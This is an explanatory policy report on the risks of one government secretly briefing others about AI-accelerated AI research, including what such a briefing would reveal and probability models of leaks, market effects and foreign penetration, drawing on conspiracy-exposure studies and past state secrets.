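# Briefing foreign governments on AI acceleration: leaks, market effects and espionage

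## What a briefing on AI acceleration would reveal, and to whom

In AI acceleration, progress in artificial intelligence speeds up because AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces their successors. People at AI companies still direct this research, but AI systems now write most of the code there and complete some projects with little supervision. Each better system speeds up the research, so the next system arrives sooner.

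A government that learns of AI acceleration at a company in its country may want to tell other governments before the public hears. An ally would want time to prepare, and a rival that found out by itself might assume the worst about why it wasn't told. A briefing is when one government officially tells another this news in confidence. It enlarges the circle, meaning everyone who knows the information, including the staff and advisers of the people formally told. It also creates new openings for a leak, which is when information leaves the circle without authorisation, deliberately or by accident, and reaches the press, a trader or another state.

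There is no public record of a secret briefing of exactly this kind, so evidence about the harm one could do has to come from formal models, AI events of 2025 and 2026, and better-documented state secrets. None of these is a close match. The content of such a briefing is easier to establish, because a fair amount of it became public in the autumn of 2026.

### How far AI acceleration has got

Developers publish figures on how much of their research AI does, and Chan, Winter and colleagues collected them in September (*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, 2026). AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. An OpenAI employee told Scribner that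 the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running experiments that humans direct (*The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, 2026).

These figures don't measure how fast AI development is moving. If AI takes over a quarter of the work but people still limit the speed of the other three quarters, the next model may not arrive any sooner. The gap between individual and company-wide gains can be large. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while outside assessors estimated that the company's overall progress was about twice as fast.

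Anthropic's safety policy uses that factor of two in its threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), to meet the threshold Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than more computing power ("compute") or other inputs. As late as August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that it had not reached a doubling.

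Anthropic then let METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, examine internal data for 11 weeks and interview about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that the researchers had found informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the main results. Since October 2025, an index of test scores for Anthropic's models has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, the researchers judged that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had doubled, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They thought AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up.

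Five days later Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had met the threshold. According to the wording quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. In the documentation for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic judged with some uncertainty that this model had not met the threshold. So one company has formally declared a doubling, based partly on a forecast.

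The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) report in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* that an independent index kept by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity accepts that AI is a fast-growing input to AI research but sees almost no evidence of AI planning and building its successors on its own. METR's researchers would mostly agree with that last point, since Anthropic's staff told them that the gains come mainly from AI assisting people.

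Chan and colleagues are more concerned with a later stage, in which AI does all of the research. Whether progress then accelerates or fades depends on the returns to research effort, which they call r. Each advance in a maturing field takes more labour than the last, but each advance in AI also supplies more labour, because AI systems are the researchers. At r = 1 the two effects cancel and progress keeps a steady pace. It accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1. The central estimates they cite, for three subfields of AI, lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so that a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Both conditions are very uncertain, because the estimates rest on limited data, and shortages of compute, tasks that are hard to automate or months-long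 training runs could each slow progress.

### From the developer to a rival government

Even within a company, people outside the research staff already know about the acceleration. At Anthropic, they came to include METR's team, whoever decided on the redactions, and probably lawyers. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that opened its sale of shares to the public, lists ten people at two outside law firms to receive copies. Lawyers on such a filing normally see an amendment before investors do, so some of them presumably knew about the threshold shortly before 10 November.

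How the news gets from there to the home government is unsettled. Companies use new systems internally first, and Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting laws either do not adequately cover this use or do not specify which indicators a company must report. A government may therefore know only what a company volunteers. Chan and colleagues urge governments to consider requiring standardised reports, to officials and outside auditors, on how likely a runaway acceleration is, whether one has begun, and how well people oversee the systems involved. This is a narrower demand than publishing the data. In the United States the obvious recipient is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI models. Fist and colleagues want Congress to give it at least $84 million a year and the power to advise senior officials directly. The people who know would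 then also include CAISI's evaluators, the officials they advise, those officials' aides, and very likely the intelligence agencies that protect AI companies from foreign threats. Legislators could learn of it too if Congress subpoenaed the full METR assessment, a document of about 100 pages, as thezvi would like.

An ally could receive the news through its head of government or its technical experts, and either would soon involve the other. A prime minister told in confidence that an American company has doubled its pace will want an expert to say whether to believe it. Britain has such experts in its AI Security Institute. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham drew on the institute's research when he warned a parliamentary committee about AI that builds itself, and that he is opening its expertise to other countries.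 Fist and colleagues also want national AI institutes to work together on managing the risks of automated research. This would help an ally judge a briefing, but it also means that those informed in an allied capital would probably include staff at a technical institute with foreign partners, as well as the leader's office and the security and finance officials who have to plan for the consequences.

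The last step is to brief a rival, which for the United States means China. Fist and colleagues recommend that Washington use its existing AI dialogue with Beijing to develop joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in capabilities. Chan and colleagues want states to set norms for reporting early-warning indicators, presumably measures like the share of research that AI does and the speed at which models improve. Neither proposal describes a secret briefing, though either would create a channel for one. In such a briefing, Washington would be informing the state whose spies it had most reason to fear, so what it shared would remain secret only from the public, the markets and other governments. It would still need to protect from China any details it left out.

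### Five layers of content

It is tempting to object that companies already publish their figures and so there is nothing left to leak. How far this is true depends on which part of the briefing one has in mind. A full briefing would contain five layers:

1. that acceleration is occurring;
2. how fast it is;
3. which company and which system are responsible;
4. the technical cause;
5. what the home government intends to do.

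AI acceleration is hardly a secret any more. Anthropic has told investors about it, and in July over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter which, as Fist and colleagues read it, claims that their employers are close to fully automating AI research. A leak revealing only that acceleration is happening would still show that a government with access to better data believes it, which is useful to know while informed outsiders disagree. A foreign intelligence service could take the leak as official confirmation and treat what had been a rumour or a company's claim as established.

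In August, the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report gave different detail on how much AI progress had sped up. The public version put the speed-up at "not yet" a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it acknowledged that the overall speed-up might plausibly have passed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Someone who read the private version in August would thus have been a couple of months ahead of the public. The numerical difference between the versions was small,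 but it lay right at the level to which Anthropic had tied its safety commitments. The range now in public is much wider, from 1.3 times the old rate (about 16 months' progress in a year) to 3 times (36 months), so a leaked figure that narrowed it would be news.

The company and the system are public only in Anthropic's case. The METR assessment covers no other developer, and it refers to three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October, as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic uses different names internally. A leak could reveal what such a model can do, where it runs and whether it is ahead of other developers' models. If the briefing concerned a company that had said nothing publicly, the leak would also reveal which company it was.

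Anthropic has withheld the technical cause of the speed-up from the public. METR could report that AI was probably responsible for most of it, about 80% on a tentative estimate, and that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but the public version leaves out the detail behind these findings. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote that disclosing what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". How much a leak would give away depends on the cause, which outsiders don't know. *Iron Makes Iron* notes that although METR ruled out training compute, companies have also enormously increased the compute they use to run their AI systems day to day. If that accounts for most of the gain, rivals already know the method and are short of chips. If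 the gain comes from a particular way of organising AI researchers or checking their work, a few pages of notes might be enough for a rival to copy it.

The home government's intentions are the only layer that companies can't publish, because they don't have that information. Many proposals are public, but they don't show what a government has decided. Fist and colleagues make 23, and Chan and colleagues suggest that states clarify whether and how they would deter another country from scaling up automated research. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety. If a briefing revealed that Washington privately planned to limit a company's research or take charge of it, no one could have anticipated that from the companies' disclosures.

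The objection therefore holds for the first layer and part of the second. It fails for most of what would make a briefing useful to an ally, since the ally could read the public figures without Washington's help. The technical cause is an exception, because a foreign leader has little use for it and the home government can leave it out.

### Three harms from a leak

One harm of a leak is that the home government loses control over timing. A government that briefs in secret presumably plans to tell allies first, then perhaps the rival, then the public once some protective measures are ready. A press report ends that sequence at a time someone else chooses. Waiting longer to prepare also has a downside, which acceleration makes worse, because at twice the old pace, a three-month delay allows what used to be six months of progress.

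The second harm is trading on the news, which requires no publicity. An official's aide who knows that a certain company has pulled ahead, or that a government is about to restrict it, can buy or sell before the news is public. The aide may hold inside information, meaning precise non-public information that would be likely to move the price of a security if published. The sums could be large, since CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* gives an expected value for Anthropic of more than $1 trillion. Anthropic put its threshold in a prospectus, which suggests that investors might care about it, but the filing lists so many risks that the inclusion of any one is weak evidence.

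The third risk is that a briefing would help a rival's spies. A foreign service would most like to have a system's model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because whoever copies them has the model. No briefing would contain those. But the service would learn where to look from the names of the company and the system, and confirmation would show that the search is worth the expense. Anthropic already warns investors about state-sponsored hackers, applicants who use false identities to get hired, and employees under pressure to hand over data. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that the company also plans to have made its AI harder to steal by the time it reaches the doubling threshold. A newspaper story is public and a suspicious trade leaves a record, but information that reaches a foreign service may leave no trace, and the home government could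 go on briefing in the belief that its secret was safe.

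## How the chance of a leak grows with the number of people told

All three harms become more likely as more people are told. To estimate how fast the risk grows, suppose that each person leaks at the same average rate of p leaks per year, regardless of what the others do and how long the secret has lasted. At p = 0.01, a hundred people would together average one leak a year.

To find the chance that one person stays quiet for t years, divide the period into many short steps. In each of m steps the person leaks with probability pt/m, so the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − pt/m)^m. This approaches exp(−pt) as the steps get shorter, where exp is the exponential function. The secret holds only if all N people stay quiet. Since they act independently, their chances multiply to exp(−pNt), and the chance of at least one leak is

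1 − exp(−pNt)

For a secret that has to last 30 days, the formula gives:

| Leaks per person per year (p) | 40 people | 200 people | 1,000 people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 3% | 15% | 56% |
| 0.1 | 28% | 81% | over 99.9% |

Both rates are assumptions, because nobody has measured a rate for news of this kind. A tenfold range is probably too narrow to cover the uncertainty.

While the chance of a leak is small, it grows almost in proportion to the number of people told, so telling five times as many people makes a leak nearly five times as likely. The chance levels off as it approaches 1, but the expected number of leaks keeps rising. At p = 0.1, 200 people would average 1.6 leaks in a month. By the same formula, a government willing to accept a 5% chance of a leak over 30 days could tell 62 people at p = 0.01 but only 6 at p = 0.1.

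### A rate from three exposed secrets

The best-known attempt to estimate p comes from work on conspiracy theories. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, asked how long a faked moon landing or a suppressed cancer cure could stay secret if everyone involved had a small chance of exposing it. His equation is

L = 1 − exp(−tφ), with φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Here L is the chance that the secret has come out by time t, and φ is the chance that at least one of the N people exposes it in a given year. When pN is small, φ is almost exactly pN, and the equation gives the same answers as the basic formula.

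Grimes calibrated the model on three secrets that had come out: PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA) that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013; the Tuskegee experiment, in which the US Public Health Service studied Black men with syphilis without treating them; and the FBI laboratory's use of unsound forensic evidence. For each, he took a headcount and the time to exposure, assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by then, and solved for p.

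| Secret | People | Years to exposure | Exposures per million people per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 |

He then applied the lowest rate, about four in a million, to popular conspiracy theories. If all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak had known about a faked moon landing, the chance of exposure would have passed 95% in under four years. He concluded more generally that conspiracies of 1,000 or more people "quickly become untenable", which is a stronger claim than his numbers justify. At his rate, a conspiracy of 1,000 people would have a 5% chance of exposure after about twelve and a half years and a 50% chance after 170.

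On this basis, a briefing to 200 people looks almost perfectly safe. The chance of a leak within 30 days is about 1 in 15,000, and the group would have an even chance of keeping the secret for some 850 years. Ross's *Can You Keep a Secret?* does a similar calculation for 100 people and finds a 4% chance of exposure in a century, rising to 95% only after about 7,327 years. Ross used this to show that Grimes's method can't rule out small conspiracies. The method also implies that a government could brief 10,000 foreign officials and expect a leak within a month from only about one such briefing in 300, which few people who have worked in government would believe.

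### Why officials probably leak more often

Grimes meant the figure to be low. He was arguing that large conspiracies would be exposed even if the conspirators were unusually good at keeping secrets, so he generally picked numbers that favoured them. A government deciding whom to brief has to err toward overestimating the chance of a leak.

The headcounts distort the estimate most. For PRISM, Grimes counted the NSA's entire staff, though he acknowledged that far fewer would have known. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, thought the true number might be in the hundreds or even the tens. If fewer people produced the same exposure, each must have been more likely to talk. If 300 people knew, p is a hundred times higher, and the chance of a leak from the 200-person briefing rises from 1 in 15,000 to 1 in 150. If 30 people knew, the chance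 is 1 in 15, a thousand times the original estimate.

Grimes also counted only the exposures that ended a secret, and most leaks do much less than that. The declassified official history of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, records over 1,500 cases of classified information reaching unauthorised people, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*. At Grimes's rate, it would take about 120 million people to produce that many leaks in three years. Most of the cases seem to have been careless talk, and some were false alarms. In 1943 investigators looked into several Protestant clergymen who had preached about the energy in uranium-235, and traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college. Other leaks were more accurate, such as a report described by the Atomic Heritage Foundation that gave the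 correct name and location of a secret city, mentioned Oppenheimer as its director and alluded to explosives. Even so, the general public didn't learn of the bomb until 1945.

The kind of leak that matters depends on the harm. A government loses control over timing when a story is detailed and credible enough that it has to respond, which is roughly what Grimes was counting. A trader or a foreign intelligence service could act on much less, such as the name of a company, so the Manhattan Project's 1,500 cases are a better guide for them. Even that count was incomplete, because the Federation of American Scientists notes that Soviet agents were later found to have penetrated the project.

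The chance of a leak also depends on what the leaker stands to lose. The philosopher Charles Pigden calls a conspiracy "defectible" if its members have little to lose and much to gain by leaving. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* applies this definition to Snowden, who leaked despite facing severe punishment. Pozen argues in *The Leaky Leviathan* that the US government almost never enforces its laws against leaking. If he is right, an official who tells a journalist over lunch that AI progress has doubled would be taking a smaller risk than Snowden did.

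In a survey reported by Time, Martin Linsky of Harvard interviewed almost 500 White House officials and members of Congress from the Johnson to the Reagan administrations, and about 42% said they had given confidential information to reporters. If they had served ten years on average, this corresponds to a rate of at least 0.05 a year, since many of them presumably leaked more than once. This rate can't be used directly as p, because the survey is decades old, much of what these people passed on may have been harmless, and p is the rate for one secret, while they handled many. For p to reach 0.1, officials would have to be about as tempted to leak this one briefing as everything else they knew put together. A rate of 0.01 is easier to defend, and it is still more than two thousand times the rate Grimes used.

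### What the criticisms leave standing

Within days of the paper's publication, readers found a mathematical error in it. Grimes had drawn a curve for 5,000 conspirators who gradually die off, in which the chance of exposure climbs to 38% after 29 years and then declines. But the chance that a secret has already come out can't decline, because nobody can make it secret again. nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website, identified the cause. Grimes had multiplied the latest rate of exposure by all the time elapsed, as if the circle had always been its current size. The right method is to add up the rate as it changes:

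L = 1 − exp(−∫φ(t) dt)

Grimes's *Correction* (2016) adopts this formula and points out that his main results stand, since they assumed a constant number of conspirators.

The same mistake would have the opposite effect on the estimate for a briefing, because more people learn the secret over time. Suppose 20 people know for the first ten days, 80 for the next ten and 200 for the last ten. That adds up to 3,000 person-days, compared with 6,000 if all 200 had known from the start. At p = 0.1, the chance of a leak is 56% instead of 81%.

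Another flaw is that φ is a yearly probability, so it can't exceed 1, and the equation never allows more than one expected exposure a year, however many people know. In 2016 Grimes calculated that 714,000 drug-company employees would take 3.17 years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, used weeks instead of years and found that about 887,000 employees would reach the same chance in 45 weeks. Most of this drop comes from the change of unit, because the larger group would still take just over three years in the yearly version. For 200 people at p = 0.1 over 30 days, the yearly version gives an 8% chance of exposure, while the basic formula gives 81% whichever unit of time is used.

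The calibration is even weaker. The FBI rate is 60 times the PRISM rate, and Robbins objected in nmrqip's thread that three cases so far apart could not yield a general value of p. The handling editor, Chris Bauch, replied that three estimates were an improvement because there had been none before. At the FBI rate, the 200-person briefing would have a 0.4% chance of leaking in 30 days.

*Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) takes up the philosopher David Coady's point that the sample can include only secrets that have come out, and nobody can count the ones that haven't. Adding more cases of the same sort wouldn't solve this problem. If, for every programme like PRISM that came out after six years, nine others of the same size had stayed secret for just as long, the true rate would be a tenth of the estimate. This bias makes p too high, while the inflated headcounts make it too low.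 Grimes thought his cautious choices outweighed the bias, which is plausible but impossible to check.

Hagen also argues that one leak is not enough to expose a secret. In 2006 an AT&T technician, Mark Klein, alleged that his company was helping the NSA to collect vast amounts of data, and two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also revealed parts of the story. These disclosures had little effect until Snowden produced documents. A leak might likewise fail to expose a briefing on AI acceleration for a while, since an anonymous claim that Washington has told London something alarming about AI would be one of many similar claims. But the figures Anthropic has made public would make the claim easier to believe than Klein's was.

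The basic formula still holds for people who leak independently and at a constant rate. Even Hagen accepts that a larger conspiracy is more likely to be exposed, all else being equal. None of the estimates of p, the rate at which each person leaks, is reliable enough to use, but a government can compare its options without knowing it. Whatever the rate, telling 200 people produces five times as many expected leaks as telling 40 for the same length of time.

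### Unequal people

People differ in how likely they are to talk. If they still act independently, the sum of their individual rates replaces pN in the formula. A few people can account for most of that sum. Suppose 190 members of a 200-person circle each leak at a rate of 0.01 a year, and the other ten at a rate of 1 a year. The chance of a leak within 30 days is 62%, and the ten account for over 80% of the expected leaks. Leaving them out would cut the chance to 14%, while halving the circle at random would cut it only to about 39%.

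It is hard to tell who is likely to leak. Hagen, drawing on Fletcher Prouty, who was the liaison between the US military and the CIA in the early 1960s, warns against judging professional secret-keepers by the habits of political operatives who talk freely. This suggests that a secret is safer if it can stay among intelligence officers. But an ally can't prepare without its political leaders, so ministers and their advisers must be told too. Most of Linsky's respondents were political officials of this kind.

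### Leaks that affect one another

People in the circle may also share a reason to talk. Suppose the coming month is equally likely to be calm or to bring a political fight over AI, and that each person's leak rate is 0.01 a year in a calm month and 0.1 a year during a fight. The chance of a leak from 200 people that month is 15% if it is calm and 81% if there is a fight, which averages to 48%. Ignoring the shared cause and giving everyone the average rate of 0.055 would put the chance at 60%. For the same average rate, shared causes therefore make a leak somewhat less likely, but the leaks that do happen tend to cluster.

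In an extreme case, if a minister wants the story out and the staff go along with it, thirty informed officials are a single source of risk. The number of people told is therefore a poor guide to the danger from a foreign government with its own reasons to publicise the news.

A leak also changes how likely other people are to leak. In Linsky's survey, 78% gave countering false or misleading information as their reason for leaking. An inaccurate story about a briefing could therefore prompt officials to correct it with accurate secret details, and a journalist with one source will be looking for another anyway. The formula covers only the first leak, so it doesn't account for how a small leak can turn into a full one.

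Investigations may lower the chance of a leak. According to the history quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, Manhattan Project officials took corrective action over more than 1,200 violations. They usually reprimanded the employee, explained how the Espionage Act might apply and warned them not to do it again. Nobody can say how many leaks this prevented. A government that has briefed an ally would struggle to do the same, because it can't reprimand another country's staff.

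### Uncounted staff

A list of the people formally briefed usually leaves out their advisers, experts and note-takers. If n people are on the list and each tells k others, n(1 + k) people know. With k = 4, a list of 40 means that 200 people know, so the 40 and 200 columns in the table at the start can describe the same briefing. If each of the 160 newcomers tells four more, the total reaches 840, and even p = 0.01 gives a 50% chance of a leak within 30 days.

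Grimes's headcounts included thousands of people who didn't know the secret, but a government is more likely to miss people who do. Some of these people know more than others. An interpreter hears everything, whereas a secretary who arranges the meeting may learn only who is coming and that the subject is AI. The philosopher M Dentith, whom Hagen quotes, made the similar point that some conspiracies look large even though only a few participants understand the aim.

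Grimes answered in 2021 that dividing up knowledge in this way can't protect a scientific conspiracy, because researchers check one another's claims. Nobody outside checks what one government tells another in private, so dividing up a briefing should lower the risk from junior staff. His answer does apply to the fact of acceleration, because outside researchers can look for it in published test scores. If they find convincing evidence, that part of the secret is out even though nobody leaked it. The formula leaves out both such discoveries and penetration, in which a hostile intelligence service has standing access to a recipient's people or systems and learns whatever the recipient learns.

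Suppose 500 people at the company and in the home government know before any foreign government is briefed. At p = 0.01, there is a 34% chance that at least one of them leaks within 30 days. Briefing another 200 people raises the chance to 44%, an increase of 10 percentage points rather than the 15 implied by the table. The home government would also find it hard to tell where a leak came from. If all 700 people are equally likely to leak, five in seven leaks would come from the original 500, even though the newly briefed ally would be the obvious suspect.

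### A secret that has to last only days

PRISM stayed secret for about six years, but a briefing might need to stay secret for only a week. Hagen notes that many conspiracies succeed with only temporary secrecy. Under the formula, a shorter deadline greatly reduces the chance of a leak. With 200 people and p = 0.1, the chance is 81% over 30 days, 32% over a week and 15% over three days.

These estimates assume that the leak rate stays constant. Robbins doubted this even for old conspiracies, since some become less important to conceal as the years pass. For a briefing, the rate probably starts high, because in the first days people are calling meetings, asking for advice and deciding who else has to know. The news is also worth most to a trader before anyone else has it. If everyone leaks at a rate of 0.5 for the first three days after hearing the news and 0.05 after that, 200 people have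 a 79% chance of a leak over 30 days, about the same as with the constant rate. But if the news is published after three days, the chance that it leaks first is 56%, compared with 15% at the constant rate.

It is uncertain whether fresh news leaks this fast. Ross argues that the usual reasons for expecting large conspiracies to be exposed don't show that this happens quickly, because investigations take time and conspirators have strong incentives to keep quiet. Officials who have been briefed would have weaker incentives to keep quiet, because a conspirator who talks risks prison and disgrace for the original offence and the officials have done nothing wrong. The officials would also lack the whistleblower's usual motive of exposing a wrong, unless they came to think the secrecy itself was wrong. Some might, given how many AI company employees signed July's public letter. British officials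 who see economic statistics shortly before publication are a closer comparison on timescale, but the figures they handle are routine.

A government could also tell most people late. Suppose it briefs 40 people at the start and the other 160 three days before publication, instead of briefing all 200 at the start. At a constant rate of 0.1, the chance of a leak over the 30 days falls from 81% to 37%. If people are most likely to talk just after they hear the news, it falls only from 79% to 62%, because the 160 people briefed late still go through their riskiest days before publication.

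## What changes when the recipients serve another government

Briefing 40 officials in London probably adds more leak risk than briefing 40 more in Washington. Washington has less control over the London officials, their government has different interests, and a hostile intelligence service may already be reading their files. The basic leak formula gives both groups the same risk because it is based only on the number of people and days.

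On paper, the American government has much more legal power over its own officials than over another government's. Pozen lists over a dozen American criminal statutes that can apply to leaks, and concludes that virtually any deliberate leak of classified information probably breaks at least one. Courts also enforce the nondisclosure agreements that American officials sign, and a suspected leaker can lose their security clearance, and usually their job with it. None of this binds a British official in the same way. American prosecutors can sometimes charge foreigners abroad, but they could not try an ally's ministerial adviser unless the ally handed over its own employee.

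The recipient's own law fills part of the gap. Britain's Official Secrets Act, for example, covers confidential information that came from another state. But the recipient decides whether to investigate. Even when the leaked secrets were its own, the United States rarely prosecuted. Pozen counts only about a dozen prosecutions over leaks to the media between 1917 and 2013. He argues that informal controls inside the government are the main restraint on leaks. Those controls depend on colleagues and superiors who object to the leak. If the secret belongs to another country, they may not object, and they may even have suggested the leak.

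Vetting has a similar limit, because the sender has to trust the results of another government's checks. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) writes that American vetting can require officials to disclose their finances, sexual preferences and drug habits, and to get approval before they travel abroad. Close allies vet their staff too, but the sender can't confirm the results for itself. Elected politicians often see secrets because of the office they hold, without any vetting, and a briefing has to reach some of them to be useful.

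A foreign government can have reasons to leak a briefing that American officials don't share. In June 2026 Washington ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models. The order cut off Britain's AI Security Institute, among others, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. If Washington had briefed London that month on how fast those models were speeding up research, a British minister who wanted the institute's access back would have had a reason to leak the briefing.

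News can get out of a foreign government in four ways. Someone leaks it deliberately for political advantage, someone makes a careless remark, a hostile intelligence service has penetrated the government, or outsiders work it out from the government's preparations. The basic formula can cover the first two, because both depend on people talking, but penetration needs a separate term.

### A chance of penetration for each government

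Suppose that in each foreign capital there is a probability q that the office receiving the briefing is penetrated. If the home government briefs G governments, and penetration of one has no bearing on the others, the chance that none is penetrated is (1 − q)^G. The secret holds only if nobody talks either, which has the chance exp(−pNt) from the basic formula. The chance of a leak is therefore

1 − exp(−pNt)(1 − q)^G

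Telling more officials at home does not change G, because an intelligence service with access to the home government would already have the secret. The table spreads the same 200 people over different numbers of foreign governments, with p = 0.01 and a secret that must be kept for 30 days. Both values of q are assumptions, since no government publishes an estimate of how thoroughly intelligence services have penetrated its allies.

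| Where the 200 people work | q = 0.05 | q = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All in the home government | 15% | 15% |
| One foreign government | 19% | 32% |
| Five foreign governments, 40 people in each | 34% | 72% |
| Ten foreign governments, 20 people in each | 49% | 91% |

With five governments and q = 0.05, the chance that at least one is penetrated is 23%, and the usual precautions barely affect it. Publishing after three days instead of 30 lowers the chance that somebody talks from 15% to under 2%, but lowers the total chance of a leak only from 34% to 24%. Telling ten people in each government instead of 40 lowers the total to 26%. Briefing two governments instead of five, with 40 people in each, lowers it to 15%.

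One weak recipient can account for most of the risk. If four governments each have a 2% chance of being penetrated and a fifth has a 30% chance, the chance that at least one is penetrated is 35%. Without the fifth, it is 8%. The home government's intelligence agencies may have a fair idea which ally is the weak one, because they watch the same hostile services, but they would rarely be certain.

These figures could be too high. Allies often share networks and buy the same software, so a single break-in may open several ministries. In the extreme case where the five governments are either all penetrated or all secure, the chance of penetration is 5% instead of 23%. The rival may also have the news already, from the company or from the home government. If there is a 30% chance that it does, briefing five allies raises the chance to 46%, an increase of 16 percentage points instead of 23.

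They could also be too low, because q covers only the office that receives the briefing, and that office will want to consult others. If a prime minister's staff pass the news to a finance ministry with weaker security, the effect is much like that of briefing another government.

Penetration can also expose more than a conversation does. An official talking to a reporter might pass on one or two facts, but an intelligence service with access to a ministry's files can copy the whole briefing, followed by the ministry's questions, the sender's answers and the resulting plans. When the recipient is the rival itself, q is 1 for that rival, and the term matters only for third countries. If Washington briefed Beijing, for example, it would still have to consider whether Russia could read what Beijing had been told.

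### Microsoft's early warnings

The closest recent case of suspected penetration involves the Microsoft Active Protections Program. Microsoft uses it to tell security firms about flaws in its software before it tells the public, so that the firms can protect their customers in time. Microsoft says these partners get technical details and occasionally proof-of-concept code, which shows how an attack on the flaw would work. Like a briefing, the programme gives outsiders sensitive information because they need time to prepare.

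In July 2025 hackers around the world exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing Whether Cyber Alert Tipped Off Chinese Hackers* (2025) reported that the company was investigating whether a leak from its early-warning programme had let Chinese hackers strike before the flaws were patched. Several security experts also suspected a leak, according to Reuters' *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*, and Microsoft and others blamed at least some of the attacks on Beijing. This doesn't prove that the programme leaked, because the hackers could have found the flaws on their own.

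After its inquiry, Microsoft reduced what it shared with firms in China and other "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments", as a spokesman put it (Bloomberg, *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws*, 2025). It now gives these firms general written descriptions instead of proof-of-concept code (Paganini, *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*, 2025).

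The reporting rule carries over best to governments. A Chinese security firm that passed on a flaw under that rule would have been obeying Chinese law, and Beijing would have had standing access to Microsoft's warnings without recruiting any spies. Before briefing an ally, a home government would need to know who else has a right to see the ally's papers, such as a parliamentary committee, a coalition partner or the members of another alliance.

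A foreign intelligence service that learned about AI acceleration from a briefing could redirect its spying and its government's spending without producing anything like the attacks that Microsoft was able to investigate.

Microsoft's remedy of sending less detail would protect the technical cause of the acceleration and perhaps the system's name, but not the fact that AI progress is accelerating.

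### Leaks that suit the recipient

Pozen's main question is why a government that condemns leaks so loudly does so little about them. He accepts the usual explanations, that leakers are hard to catch and trials would expose further secrets, as real difficulties, but thinks officials could stop many more leaks if they wanted to. One reason they don't is that leaders like to release information anonymously. If every anonymous story came from the leader's office, readers would learn to discount such stories as propaganda, so real leaks make the authorised ones more believable. Tolerating leaks also placates people in Congress and the press who want more openness, and it eases some of the problems caused by classifying too much.

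Many disclosures are neither fully authorised nor fully unauthorised. Pozen calls them "pleaks", a cross between plants and leaks. An adviser might tell a reporter something, believing, probably correctly, that the minister will be pleased. If a government that has briefed an ally complains about such a disclosure, the ally's leader can honestly deny having approved it. Pozen is writing about the United States, but he finds that the British and American legal regimes on leaks have largely converged, at least as far as outsiders can observe.

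His theory probably understates the problem for secrets that come from abroad. The American government has a reason to limit its officials' leaks of American secrets, because it bears most of the damage. It has less reason to limit their leaks of British secrets, because most of that damage falls on Britain.

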